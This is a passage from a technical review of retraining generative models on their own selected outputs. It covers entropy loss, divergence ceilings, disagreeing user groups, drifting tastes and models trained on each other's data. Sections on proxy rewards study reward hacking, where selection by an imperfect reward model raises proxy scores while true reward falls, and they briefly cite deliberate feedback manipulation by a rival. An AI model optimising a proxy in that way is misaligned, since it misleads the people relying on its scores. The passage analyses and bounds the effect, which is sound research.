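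For problems with a checkable answer, an exact fit would reach full accuracy in one round. If a model solves a problem 20% of the time and trains only on its correct solutions, the next model would solve it every time, and the divergence for that prompt would be log 5, or 1.61 nats. Real models improve over many rounds, so their later gains must come from things the exact theory leaves out, such as incomplete fitting and learning that carries over between problems.

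Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025, *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*) ran RAFT on mathematics problems, using 1,024 prompts per round and four answers per prompt. They also tried RAFT++, which corrects for slightly outdated samples and limits the size of updates. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, on three benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion parameters | Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters |
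|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |

The theory's main prediction, that training on chosen outputs raises average reward, clearly held. RAFT-style training improved faster than GRPO for the first 100 to 200 rounds, but then its gains slowed and GRPO overtook it. Xiong and colleagues link the slowdown to a rapid fall in entropy, which left the model with fewer new solutions to discover. GRPO, which also trains on wrong answers, lost entropy more slowly.

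Other studies found an earlier limit. *Echo Chamber* (2025) sampled 64 solutions to each school mathematics problem from small models with 150 million parameters, then trained a copy of the original model on the distinct correct solutions. After three rounds, one model was still below 45% accuracy, compared with 60% after standard reinforcement learning.

In *Progress-Aware Distillation for Mitigating Stagnation in Small Language Model Agents* (2026), accuracy rose from 55.5% to 58.6%, 61.2% and 62.1% over the first three rounds, then fell to 61.0% in the fourth. The method uses the student model's own attempts for distillation and does more than filter them by reward, so the result is only indirect evidence about the loop. The small decline could also be noise.

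### What happened to diversity and divergence

One model can solve more problems than another on the first attempt but fewer when both get many attempts. Researchers measure success over k attempts with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k answers is correct. Suppose one model has a 10% chance of solving any problem on each attempt, and another always solves half the problems but never the rest. The second has the higher pass@1, 50% against 10%, but the first has the higher pass@16, 81% against 50%.

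Kruszewski and colleagues saw this reversal on 200 Lean problems held out from training. The GRPO-trained model led at pass@1, but the initial model had overtaken it by pass@16. Many problems of medium difficulty became easy, while some hard ones were no longer solved within 256 attempts. With an exact fit, the probability of a correct answer never falls for any prompt, so pass@k could not fall either.

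They trace the loss to the direction of the divergence that training minimises. Their target is the initial model restricted to correct answers, which is also the distribution that the pure loop approaches when correctness is the reward. Reinforcement learning minimises the divergence of the model from this target, which strongly penalises wrong answers but not missing correct ones. Maximum likelihood minimises the divergence of the target from the model, which penalises missing correct answers. As with BOND, the choice of divergence matters only because the fit is imperfect. The best coverage at 256 attempts came from an objective closer to maximum likelihood.

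Entropy falls rapidly under RAFT, which also uses maximum likelihood, because RAFT draws its training data from the newest model in every round. Answers that become rare therefore drop out of later data. By contrast, the target of Kruszewski and colleagues is always based on the initial model, which can still produce those answers.

Falling entropy is not always a loss of useful variety. Huang and colleagues split a model's entropy into three parts. If ρ is the probability of a correct answer, then

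total entropy = h(ρ) + ρ × (entropy of correct answers) + (1 − ρ) × (entropy of wrong answers)

Here h(ρ) is the entropy of whether an answer is correct, at most 0.69 nats. In their experiments, wrong answers usually had several times the entropy of correct ones. If wrong answers have 20 nats and correct ones have 5, raising accuracy from 25% to 75% lowers total entropy from 16.8 to 9.3 nats, even though the correct answers are as varied as before. An exact fit would lower entropy only in this harmless way.

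Huang and colleagues also found the harmful kind. Without a penalty on divergence, their models did better on problems similar to the training set but collapsed on much harder ones. They therefore designed a penalty only on changes in the relative probabilities of correct answers. When it and an ordinary KL penalty preserved these relative probabilities about equally well, the new penalty allowed higher accuracy.

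The ordinary divergence from the initial model is a poor measure of this kind of loss. In *ReCo* (2026), two versions of reinforcement learning finished with KL values on a similar scale, but one had an entropy of 0.164 and the other 0.041. Divergence can also exceed what the gain in accuracy requires. Chen and colleagues used their heavily trained models as teachers for the original models, under a limit on divergence. The resulting models performed as well as their teachers or better, with a much smaller divergence. This excess does not occur in the theory for unlimited K, because an exponential tilt has the smallest possible divergence for its average reward.

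These experiments mostly use reinforcement learning, which also learns from wrong answers, so they do not test the pure loop directly. In RAFT, divergence from the initial model rose faster early in training than in GRPO, but Xiong and colleagues do not compare it with the theoretical ceilings t log K and log(1/m). To make that comparison, one would need to estimate m, the initial model's probability of a correct answer, for each prompt. A developer could do this before training for prompts where correct answers are common enough to appear in a few hundred samples.

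## When the reward is wrong, disputed or changing

The theory so far assumes one fixed reward that scores every output correctly. The ceiling on divergence in the mixed loop hardly depends on this assumption. A chooser can pick x only if the set contains x, and a set of K outputs contains K p_t(x) copies of x on average. The selection weight H(x) therefore cannot exceed K, even if the chooser is mistaken, dishonest or fickle. The proof uses no other fact about the chooser, so the ceiling still holds under the same conditions. The claim that average reward rises depends more on the assumption, because it applies only to the reward used to choose.

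### A proxy for what people want

A reward model is an imperfect proxy for what people want, which researchers call the true reward. The theorems guarantee a rise only in the average proxy reward. By the covariance identity, the average true reward changes by the covariance between the true reward and the selection weight H, so it falls whenever outputs with a high true reward tend to have a low weight.

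Suppose hard best-of-2 selects by a proxy with continuous scores. Let u be an output's rank by the proxy under the initial model, from 0 to 1, and let the average true reward of outputs at rank u be u − u^10. The average true reward then rises with the proxy up to about the 77th percentile and falls to zero at the top. A proxy that favours long answers might behave like this if extra length helps at first and later only pads the answer.

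For the best of n outputs, the average of u^k is n/(n + k), so the average true reward is n/(n + 1) − n/(n + 10). Since t rounds of hard best-of-2 have the same effect as one round of best-of-2^t, setting n = 2^t in this formula gives the average true reward after t rounds.

| Round | Equivalent best-of-n | Average proxy percentile | Average true reward | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 50 | 0.41 | 0 |
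| 1 | 2 | 67 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 4 | 80 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 8 | 89 | 0.44 | 1.20 |
| 4 | 16 | 94 | 0.33 | 1.84 |
| 5 | 32 | 97 | 0.21 | 2.50 |

The true reward peaks in the second round and falls below its starting value by the fourth. The proxy scores rise throughout, so the decline is not visible in them.

Reference data limit the damage because they make up a fraction 1 − s of every later model. If the loop starts from the reference distribution and the true reward is never negative, the average true reward cannot fall below 1 − s times its starting value. In the example, s = 0.4 guarantees an average of at least 0.25, and the average settles at 0.43, slightly above its starting value.

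A small divergence from the initial model also limits the damage a wrong proxy reward can do. Aminian and colleagues use Pinsker's inequality to show that a divergence of D nats can raise the average of a reward between 0 and R_max by at most R_max √(D/2). The same bound applies to a fall, so a divergence of 0.02 nats can change the average of any reward between 0 and 1 by at most 0.1, however wrong the proxy is.

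### Where true reward peaks

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) examines how true reward changes as selection by a proxy becomes stronger under hard and soft best-of-n, neither of which retrains the model. It distinguishes four patterns: true reward can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall ("reward hacking"), or fall and then rise.

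They claim in their first theorem that no other pattern is possible for any bounded, non-negative true reward, which is too general. Suppose outputs have true reward 1 if their proxy rank is between the 90th and 99.9th percentiles or above the 99.9999th, and 0 otherwise. Under best-of-n, the average true reward is 10% for n = 1, 95% for n = 50, 1% for n = 10,000 and almost 100% for n = 10 million, so it changes direction twice. For best-of-n and exponential tilts, the conclusion holds if the true reward changes direction at most once as the proxy increases, as in the example with u − u^10.

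Khalaf and colleagues also derive equations for where the peak occurs. For hard best-of-n, the equation gives n = √10, or about 3.2, in that example. For soft best-of-n, true reward peaks at the sharpness where its covariance with the proxy is zero. In the pure loop with unlimited K, the same condition follows from the tilted model's formula, because the average true reward changes at the rate Cov(true reward, proxy) as t increases. A developer with trusted ratings for a sample of outputs could therefore estimate the covariance after each round and stop when it reaches zero.

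In a controlled experiment, a language model with 1.4 billion parameters wrote 60,000 answers to one prompt. True reward equalled the proxy except among the answers with the highest proxy scores, where it fell as the proxy rose. Even when only the top 5% of answers had wrong scores, soft selection with the best sharpness achieved about 10% more true reward than hard selection once n reached about 50.

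A second experiment used proxies trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, in some cases with a quarter of the labels wrong. A larger reward model supplied the "true" scores. In some runs true reward rose and then fell, and tuning n or the sharpness avoided the fall. If a proxy conflicted with the true scores from the start, not selecting at all worked best. The larger reward model is also a proxy for human judgement, so these experiments measure disagreement between two reward models.

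### When two outputs score almost the same

A tiny scoring error can determine what a pure loop ends up producing. Suppose the initial model produces outputs A and B equally often, and A's true reward is 0.005 higher. If the scorer overrates B by 0.01, B scores 0.005 higher than A, and the loop eventually produces only B.

Zhao and colleagues prove a general version. If the initial model produces outputs whose rewards are below the top but within η of it, an error of at most η in each reward can make the pure loop converge to an entirely different set of outputs. The loss of reward is small, however, because an output can overtake the best one only if its true reward is within 2η of the maximum.

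The takeover is also slow. If A's reward is 0.01 higher than B's and K is unlimited, each round multiplies the odds of A by e^0.01. A's share rises from 50% to 52.5% after 10 rounds, 73% after 100 and 99% after 500. A developer who stops after ten rounds would barely notice such an error.

With enough reference data, the outcome changes continuously with the rewards. For s below 1/K, Zhao and colleagues prove that errors of at most η move the model by no more than

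η sK / (4(1 − sK))

in total variation, in any round and in the long run. With K = 2 and s = 0.4, this bound is exactly η. For unlimited K they prove continuity without giving a rate, under a condition on the reference data similar to the one for convergence.

The table shows the long-run share of A for K = 2 when A and B are equally common in the initial model and in the reference data.

| Reward of A minus reward of B | Pure loop | Mixed loop, s = 0.4 | Mixed loop, s = 0.9 |
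|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100% | 50.1% | 51.1% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| −0.01 | 0% | 49.9% | 48.9% |

In this case the outcome remains continuous even at s = 0.9, which is far above the limit of 1/2 in the theorem.

Errors can also be deliberate. Wei and Zhang consider a company that recruits people to give misleading feedback to a rival's model. They find that even small, targeted manipulation can gradually steer the loop away from what real users want, and identify conditions under which retraining remains robust. The reward implied by the corrupted choices may still rise, but this does not guarantee that the users' own reward will. In the mixed loop, the ceiling on divergence still holds when the synthetic share is below 1/K.

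### Two groups of users

People also disagree about which outputs are good, and the effect of this disagreement depends on whether one person judges the whole set. In the model of Zhao and colleagues, each output in a set is scored according to an independent random taste, as if by a different user. For unlimited K, the theory then still holds, with the average of e^r over users in place of e^r. Suppose 60% of users give output A an e^r of 3 and output B an e^r of 1, while the other 40% do the reverse. The averages are 2.2 for A and 1.8 for B, so A takes over the pure loop.

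In *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, Falahati and colleagues let a single reward govern each comparison. It is r_1 with probability q and r_2 otherwise. For unlimited K the selection weight is

H(x) = q e^(r_1(x)) / E[e^(r_1)] + (1 − q) e^(r_2(x)) / E[e^(r_2)]

The separate denominators can preserve both outputs. As A becomes common, the first group's average rises, so its choices do less to increase A's share. The second group's average falls, so its choices favour the rare output B more strongly. With the same rewards as before and q = 0.6, the two effects balance when A makes up 70% of the outputs. The model reaches this balance from any starting point that includes both outputs.

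The main results for two rewards make four assumptions:

- Both rewards are bounded.
- The sets of outputs within ε of each reward's maximum do not overlap, and the initial model produces both.
- Each reward gives the other group's favourites a score clearly below its own maximum, by at least Δ_1 − ε for r_1 and Δ_2 − ε for r_2.
- Outputs outside the two sets have a selection weight below some fixed number less than 1 in every round.

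Probability then concentrates on the two sets of favourites. The "leakage" κ_i = e^(−(Δ_i − 2ε)) measures how much each reward still supports the other group's favourites. If q is between κ_1 and 1 − κ_2, the share of the first group's favourites eventually lies between

(q − κ_1)/(1 − κ_1) and q/(1 − κ_2)

For two outputs, R is again the ratio of e^r for a group's favourite to e^r for the other output, and the leakage is 1/R. The groups balance when the share of A is (q(R + 1) − 1)/(R − 1). If this value falls outside 0 to 1, one output disappears.

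| First group's share of comparisons, q | Long-run share of A, R = 3 | Range from the two bounds, R = 3 | Long-run share of A, R = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 25–75% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 70% | 40–90% | 60% |
| 0.7 | 90% | 55–100% | 70% |
| 0.9 | 100% | 85–100% | 91% |

When preferences are strong, each group's favourites end up with roughly that group's share of the comparisons. When they are weak, the majority gets more than its share, and with R = 3 a group that makes a quarter of the choices or fewer loses its favourite altogether.

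### Compromises and bargaining

The fourth assumption rules out a successful compromise. Suppose q = 0.5 and both groups give a third output C an e^r of 2.5, compared with 3 for their own favourite and 1 for the other group's. If the model produces A and B equally often, the average e^r is 2 for both groups, so C has a selection weight of 1.25. Once the model produces C, it therefore spreads and eventually replaces A and B.

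Falahati and colleagues observed a similar transition in a simulation with two clusters of points. Both clusters survived when the groups' favourite points were far apart, but the model collapsed toward a region between them when the distance was below about 2.

They interpret the limit as a bargain. In John Nash's bargaining solution, the parties choose the outcome that maximises the product of their gains over what each would get without an agreement. The weighted version raises each gain to a power before multiplying. Let P_1 and P_2 be distributions over the two groups' favourites, and suppose the groups choose among the mixtures αP_1 + (1 − α)P_2. Each group's fallback is the average reward it gets when all the outputs are the other group's favourites. The first group's gain is then proportional to α and the second's to 1 − α. The weighted product is proportional to α^q (1 − α)^(1 −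 q), which is largest at α = q.

This result is almost built into the definitions, because only mixtures of two fixed distributions are allowed and the size of the rewards cancels out. A more general version includes compromises. Define

W(p) = q log E_p[e^(r_1)] + (1 − q) log E_p[e^(r_2)]

This is the logarithm of a weighted Nash product in which each group's payoff is its average e^r and its fallback is zero. With unlimited K, W rises every round. Jensen's inequality gives

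W(p_{t+1}) − W(p_t) ≥ sum of p_t(x) H(x) log H(x) = D_KL(p_{t+1} || p_t)

W is also concave. If p_* maximizes W, the gaps between W and its maximum, summed over all rounds, total at most D_KL(p_* || p_0). W therefore approaches its maximum whenever this divergence is finite.

The original claim that reward rises holds only for this joint measure. One group's average can fall. In the example with q = 0.6, the second group's average e^r drops from 2 to 1.6 when A's share rises from 50% to 70%. Disagreement can also reduce divergence. If each group's favourites start with 10% of the probability, selection by one group moves the pure loop log 10 (2.30 nats) from the initial model. Selection by two equally influential groups with strongly opposed tastes moves it only log 5 (1.61 nats).

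### Why a minority needs large comparison sets

These results assume unlimited K. With K = 2, a minority cannot protect its favourite in the two-output model. When a pair contains both A and B, selection picks A with a fixed probability, 55% for R = 3 and q = 0.6. Since this probability does not depend on how common A is, A's share rises every round until B disappears.

Suppose each group always picks its own favourite when the set contains it. While B, the minority's favourite, is rare, the fraction of sets containing it is about K times its share of the model's outputs, and the minority judges a fraction 1 − q of those sets. B therefore survives only if K(1 − q) is greater than 1. With q = 0.6, B's long-run share is 0% for K = 2, 20% for K = 3, 32% for K = 4 and nearly 40% for K = 10. A larger K allows more divergence in the mixed loop, but here it also raises B's share.

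### Images of several classes and texts of two lengths

Falahati and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with up to five rewards, each favouring one class of photograph. Using more rewards preserved more variety, with the entropy of the class shares rising from 1.10 nats for two equally likely rewards to 1.69 for five. Image quality also improved, as FID fell from 77.6 to 35.9.

Unequal influence with two rewards gave a less favourable result.

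| Probability of the less frequent reward | Entropy of the classes, in nats | Entropy of an exact two-class mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.10 | 0.69 |
| 0.4 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.61 |
| 0.2 | 0.11 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.33 |

When the probability was 0.3 or less, the model produced almost only one class, whereas the theory for strong preferences predicts that the minority's class keeps roughly its share. A small K could explain this, since K = 3 would eliminate a 30% minority and preserve a 40% one. But the experiment kept one image in 20, which suggests K = 20. Inexact retraining could also be the cause.

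In the language experiment, GPT-2, a small language model, trained on texts chosen for their length. Two rewards had different target word counts, and each subtracted one unit for every word above or below its target. The further apart the targets were, the higher the entropy of the text lengths remained. This rules out a collapse to a single length, but entropy alone doesn't show whether the model wrote texts of the two preferred lengths or of many lengths in between.

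### An owner and a public

In a platform's training loop, selection may happen in two stages. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Game*, describe a model's owner, who selects the outputs for training, and a public, which selects what to share from the released model's outputs. The shared outputs join the dataset. The paper states three results about the long run:

- If the owner and the public have the same favourites, only those survive.
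- If their favourites overlap, only the shared ones survive.
- If they have no favourites in common, the owner's survive and the public decides which of them remain.

The equations do not support the public's role in these results. They set the next model equal to the owner's selection and treat the owner's next pool as a sample from that model, so the public's picks never affect training. As written, the process is the pure loop with the owner's reward, which preserves all the owner's favourites in their initial proportions.

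Suppose the public's picks did train the model. If each party selected once with unlimited comparisons, every output's probability would be multiplied by e^(r_O + r_P), where r_O and r_P are the owner's and the public's rewards, and then rescaled. Repeating this would favour the outputs with the highest summed reward. Outputs that both parties rate highest would come to dominate if any exist, as the paper claims. If there are none, a compromise could dominate. For example, if the owner scores three outputs 3, 0 and 2, and the public scores them 0, 3 and 2, the third output would dominate because its sum is 4 and the others' is 3, although it is neither party's favourite. The average summed reward would rise, but either party's own average reward might not.

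*The Alignment Game* also presents an impossibility theorem. When the owner and the public have different favourites, no mechanism of this kind can preserve both favourites, give both parties equal influence and reach a result that does not depend on the initial model. The abstract extends this claim to every repeated selection process based on Bradley-Terry choice, which is too broad. The two-output model with R = 3 and unlimited K satisfies all three conditions if a fair coin decides which of two rewards is used for each comparison. It then always ends with half A and half B, provided it starts with some of each.

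### Tastes that follow the model

Users' tastes can also change in response to what a model shows them. Wei and colleagues represent users' tastes by a vector w and the relevant features of each output by a vector of length 1. The reward is their inner product multiplied by the sharpness factor τ. After each round, w moves a fraction β of the way toward the average features of the new model's outputs.

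Suppose outputs A and B have perpendicular feature vectors, τ = 1, β = 0.1 and K is unlimited. Users initially give B a reward 0.1 higher than A's, but the model produces A 80% of the time. In the pure loop, A's share falls to 78% in the second round while users' tastes shift towards A, then rises and passes 99% in round 14. If tastes had stayed fixed, the model would have ended up producing B almost all the time.

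The loop has produced the worst possible result by the users' original tastes and the best by their final tastes. The claim that average reward rises therefore fails for any fixed measure of what users wanted at the start. The divergence is still small, log(1/0.8) or 0.22 nats, because A was already common.

In the pure loop, any output can be an equilibrium in which the model produces nothing else and users' tastes match that output's features. Wei and colleagues prove that such an equilibrium attracts nearby states if no other output has the same features, and they call this "winner lock-in". The theorem's starting conditions are strict; in the two-output example, A must make up more than 87.5% of the outputs and w must be within 0.25 of A's feature vector. The example above locks in from outside this range, but the theorem does not show that every initial advantage leads to lock-in.

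In the CIFAR-10 experiment, users who initially preferred aeroplanes drove the share of aeroplanes from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds, and users who initially preferred cats drove the model toward cats. But with β = 0.01, the initial tastes still had 82% of the weight in w after 20 rounds. A fixed reward would have produced much the same outcome, so these runs are weak evidence for the effect of drift. Runs with other values of β also showed lock-in.

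With enough reference data, the model and the tastes converge to a single equilibrium from any starting point. Wei and colleagues prove this if

s × (2R(2 + R) + 4τR²) < 1

where R = e^(2τ). The second term is the extra cost of drift. For R = 3, it lowers the permitted synthetic share from 1/30 to about 1/50. The speed of the drift, β, does not appear in the condition.

The true threshold can be far higher than the theorem's. In the two-output example with τ = 1 and equal amounts of A and B in the reference data, there is a single equilibrium for synthetic shares up to 2/3, whereas the theorem requires a share below 0.3%. Above 2/3, the starting point again affects where the model settles. With s = 0.8, it settles at 81% A or 81% B.

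At equilibrium, users' tastes equal the average features of the model's outputs. Reference data therefore affect both what the model produces and what users come to like. A unique equilibrium is predictable, but it may not match what users wanted before they used the model.

### Models that train on each other's outputs

A model may also train on the outputs of other models, for instance when developers collect images from the web. Zhang and colleagues study two models whose training data combine real examples, unselected generated examples and user-selected examples. Each model's generated data can come from that model or from the other one.

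The bound on divergence can still hold after this change. If both models produce the same kind of output, start from the same reference distribution and use the same synthetic share below 1/K, the earlier proof still works, because selection can make an output at most K times as common as it was in the model that generated it. But if the reference data differ, one model can learn to produce outputs that appear in the other's data but that its own initial version could never produce. Its divergence from that initial version is then infinite.

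Average reward may not rise even if users always choose well for their own model. Zhang and colleagues calculate how the long-run average reward changes as the share of chosen data increases. The chosen data directly push the model's parameters in a particular direction, and the interaction between the models can then amplify, weaken or reverse this push.

They illustrate the reversal with a text model and an image model, each described by two numbers. Their values do not satisfy the convergence condition, because one disturbance grows by a factor of 1.64 each time it passes through both models. The reversal can also happen in a stable system. Let a model have two traits, x and y, and let only x affect the reward. Choosing a fraction h of its data pushes x up by h and y down by h. The other model returns 0.3 of each trait as a contribution to the other trait, and 0.8 of y as a contribution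 to y. In equilibrium,

x = 0.3y + h and y = 0.3x + 0.8y − h

The solution is x = −0.91h and y = −6.36h. Selection raises x at first but also lowers y. The other model keeps reinforcing the lower y, which pulls x below its initial value, so more selection reduces reward in the long run.

Zhang and colleagues tested the effect with two image models trained on CIFAR-10, one with a reward for warm colours and the other for cool colours. At first, half of each model's training data were real images and half were chosen images. They then added 2,000 chosen images for the warm model, raising its chosen share to 60%. The warm model's reward rose when at most 30% of its generated data came from the cool model, but fell in the setting with a larger share. In that setting, many of the added images conflicted with the warm model's own reward, so this is a simpler problem than the reversal in the two-trait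 example.

Another experiment paired a language model that summarised long articles with one that paraphrased short texts, and trained each only on data from the other. Each model's reward on its own task barely changed, but each did better on the other's type of input. Selected data from another model can therefore improve a model on inputs its own users never supply.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the two models converge to a unique stable state if the share of real data is large enough. In that state, each model's average reward differs from what it would be with training on real data alone by at most a constant times the share of generated data, which limits both the harm and the benefit of selection.
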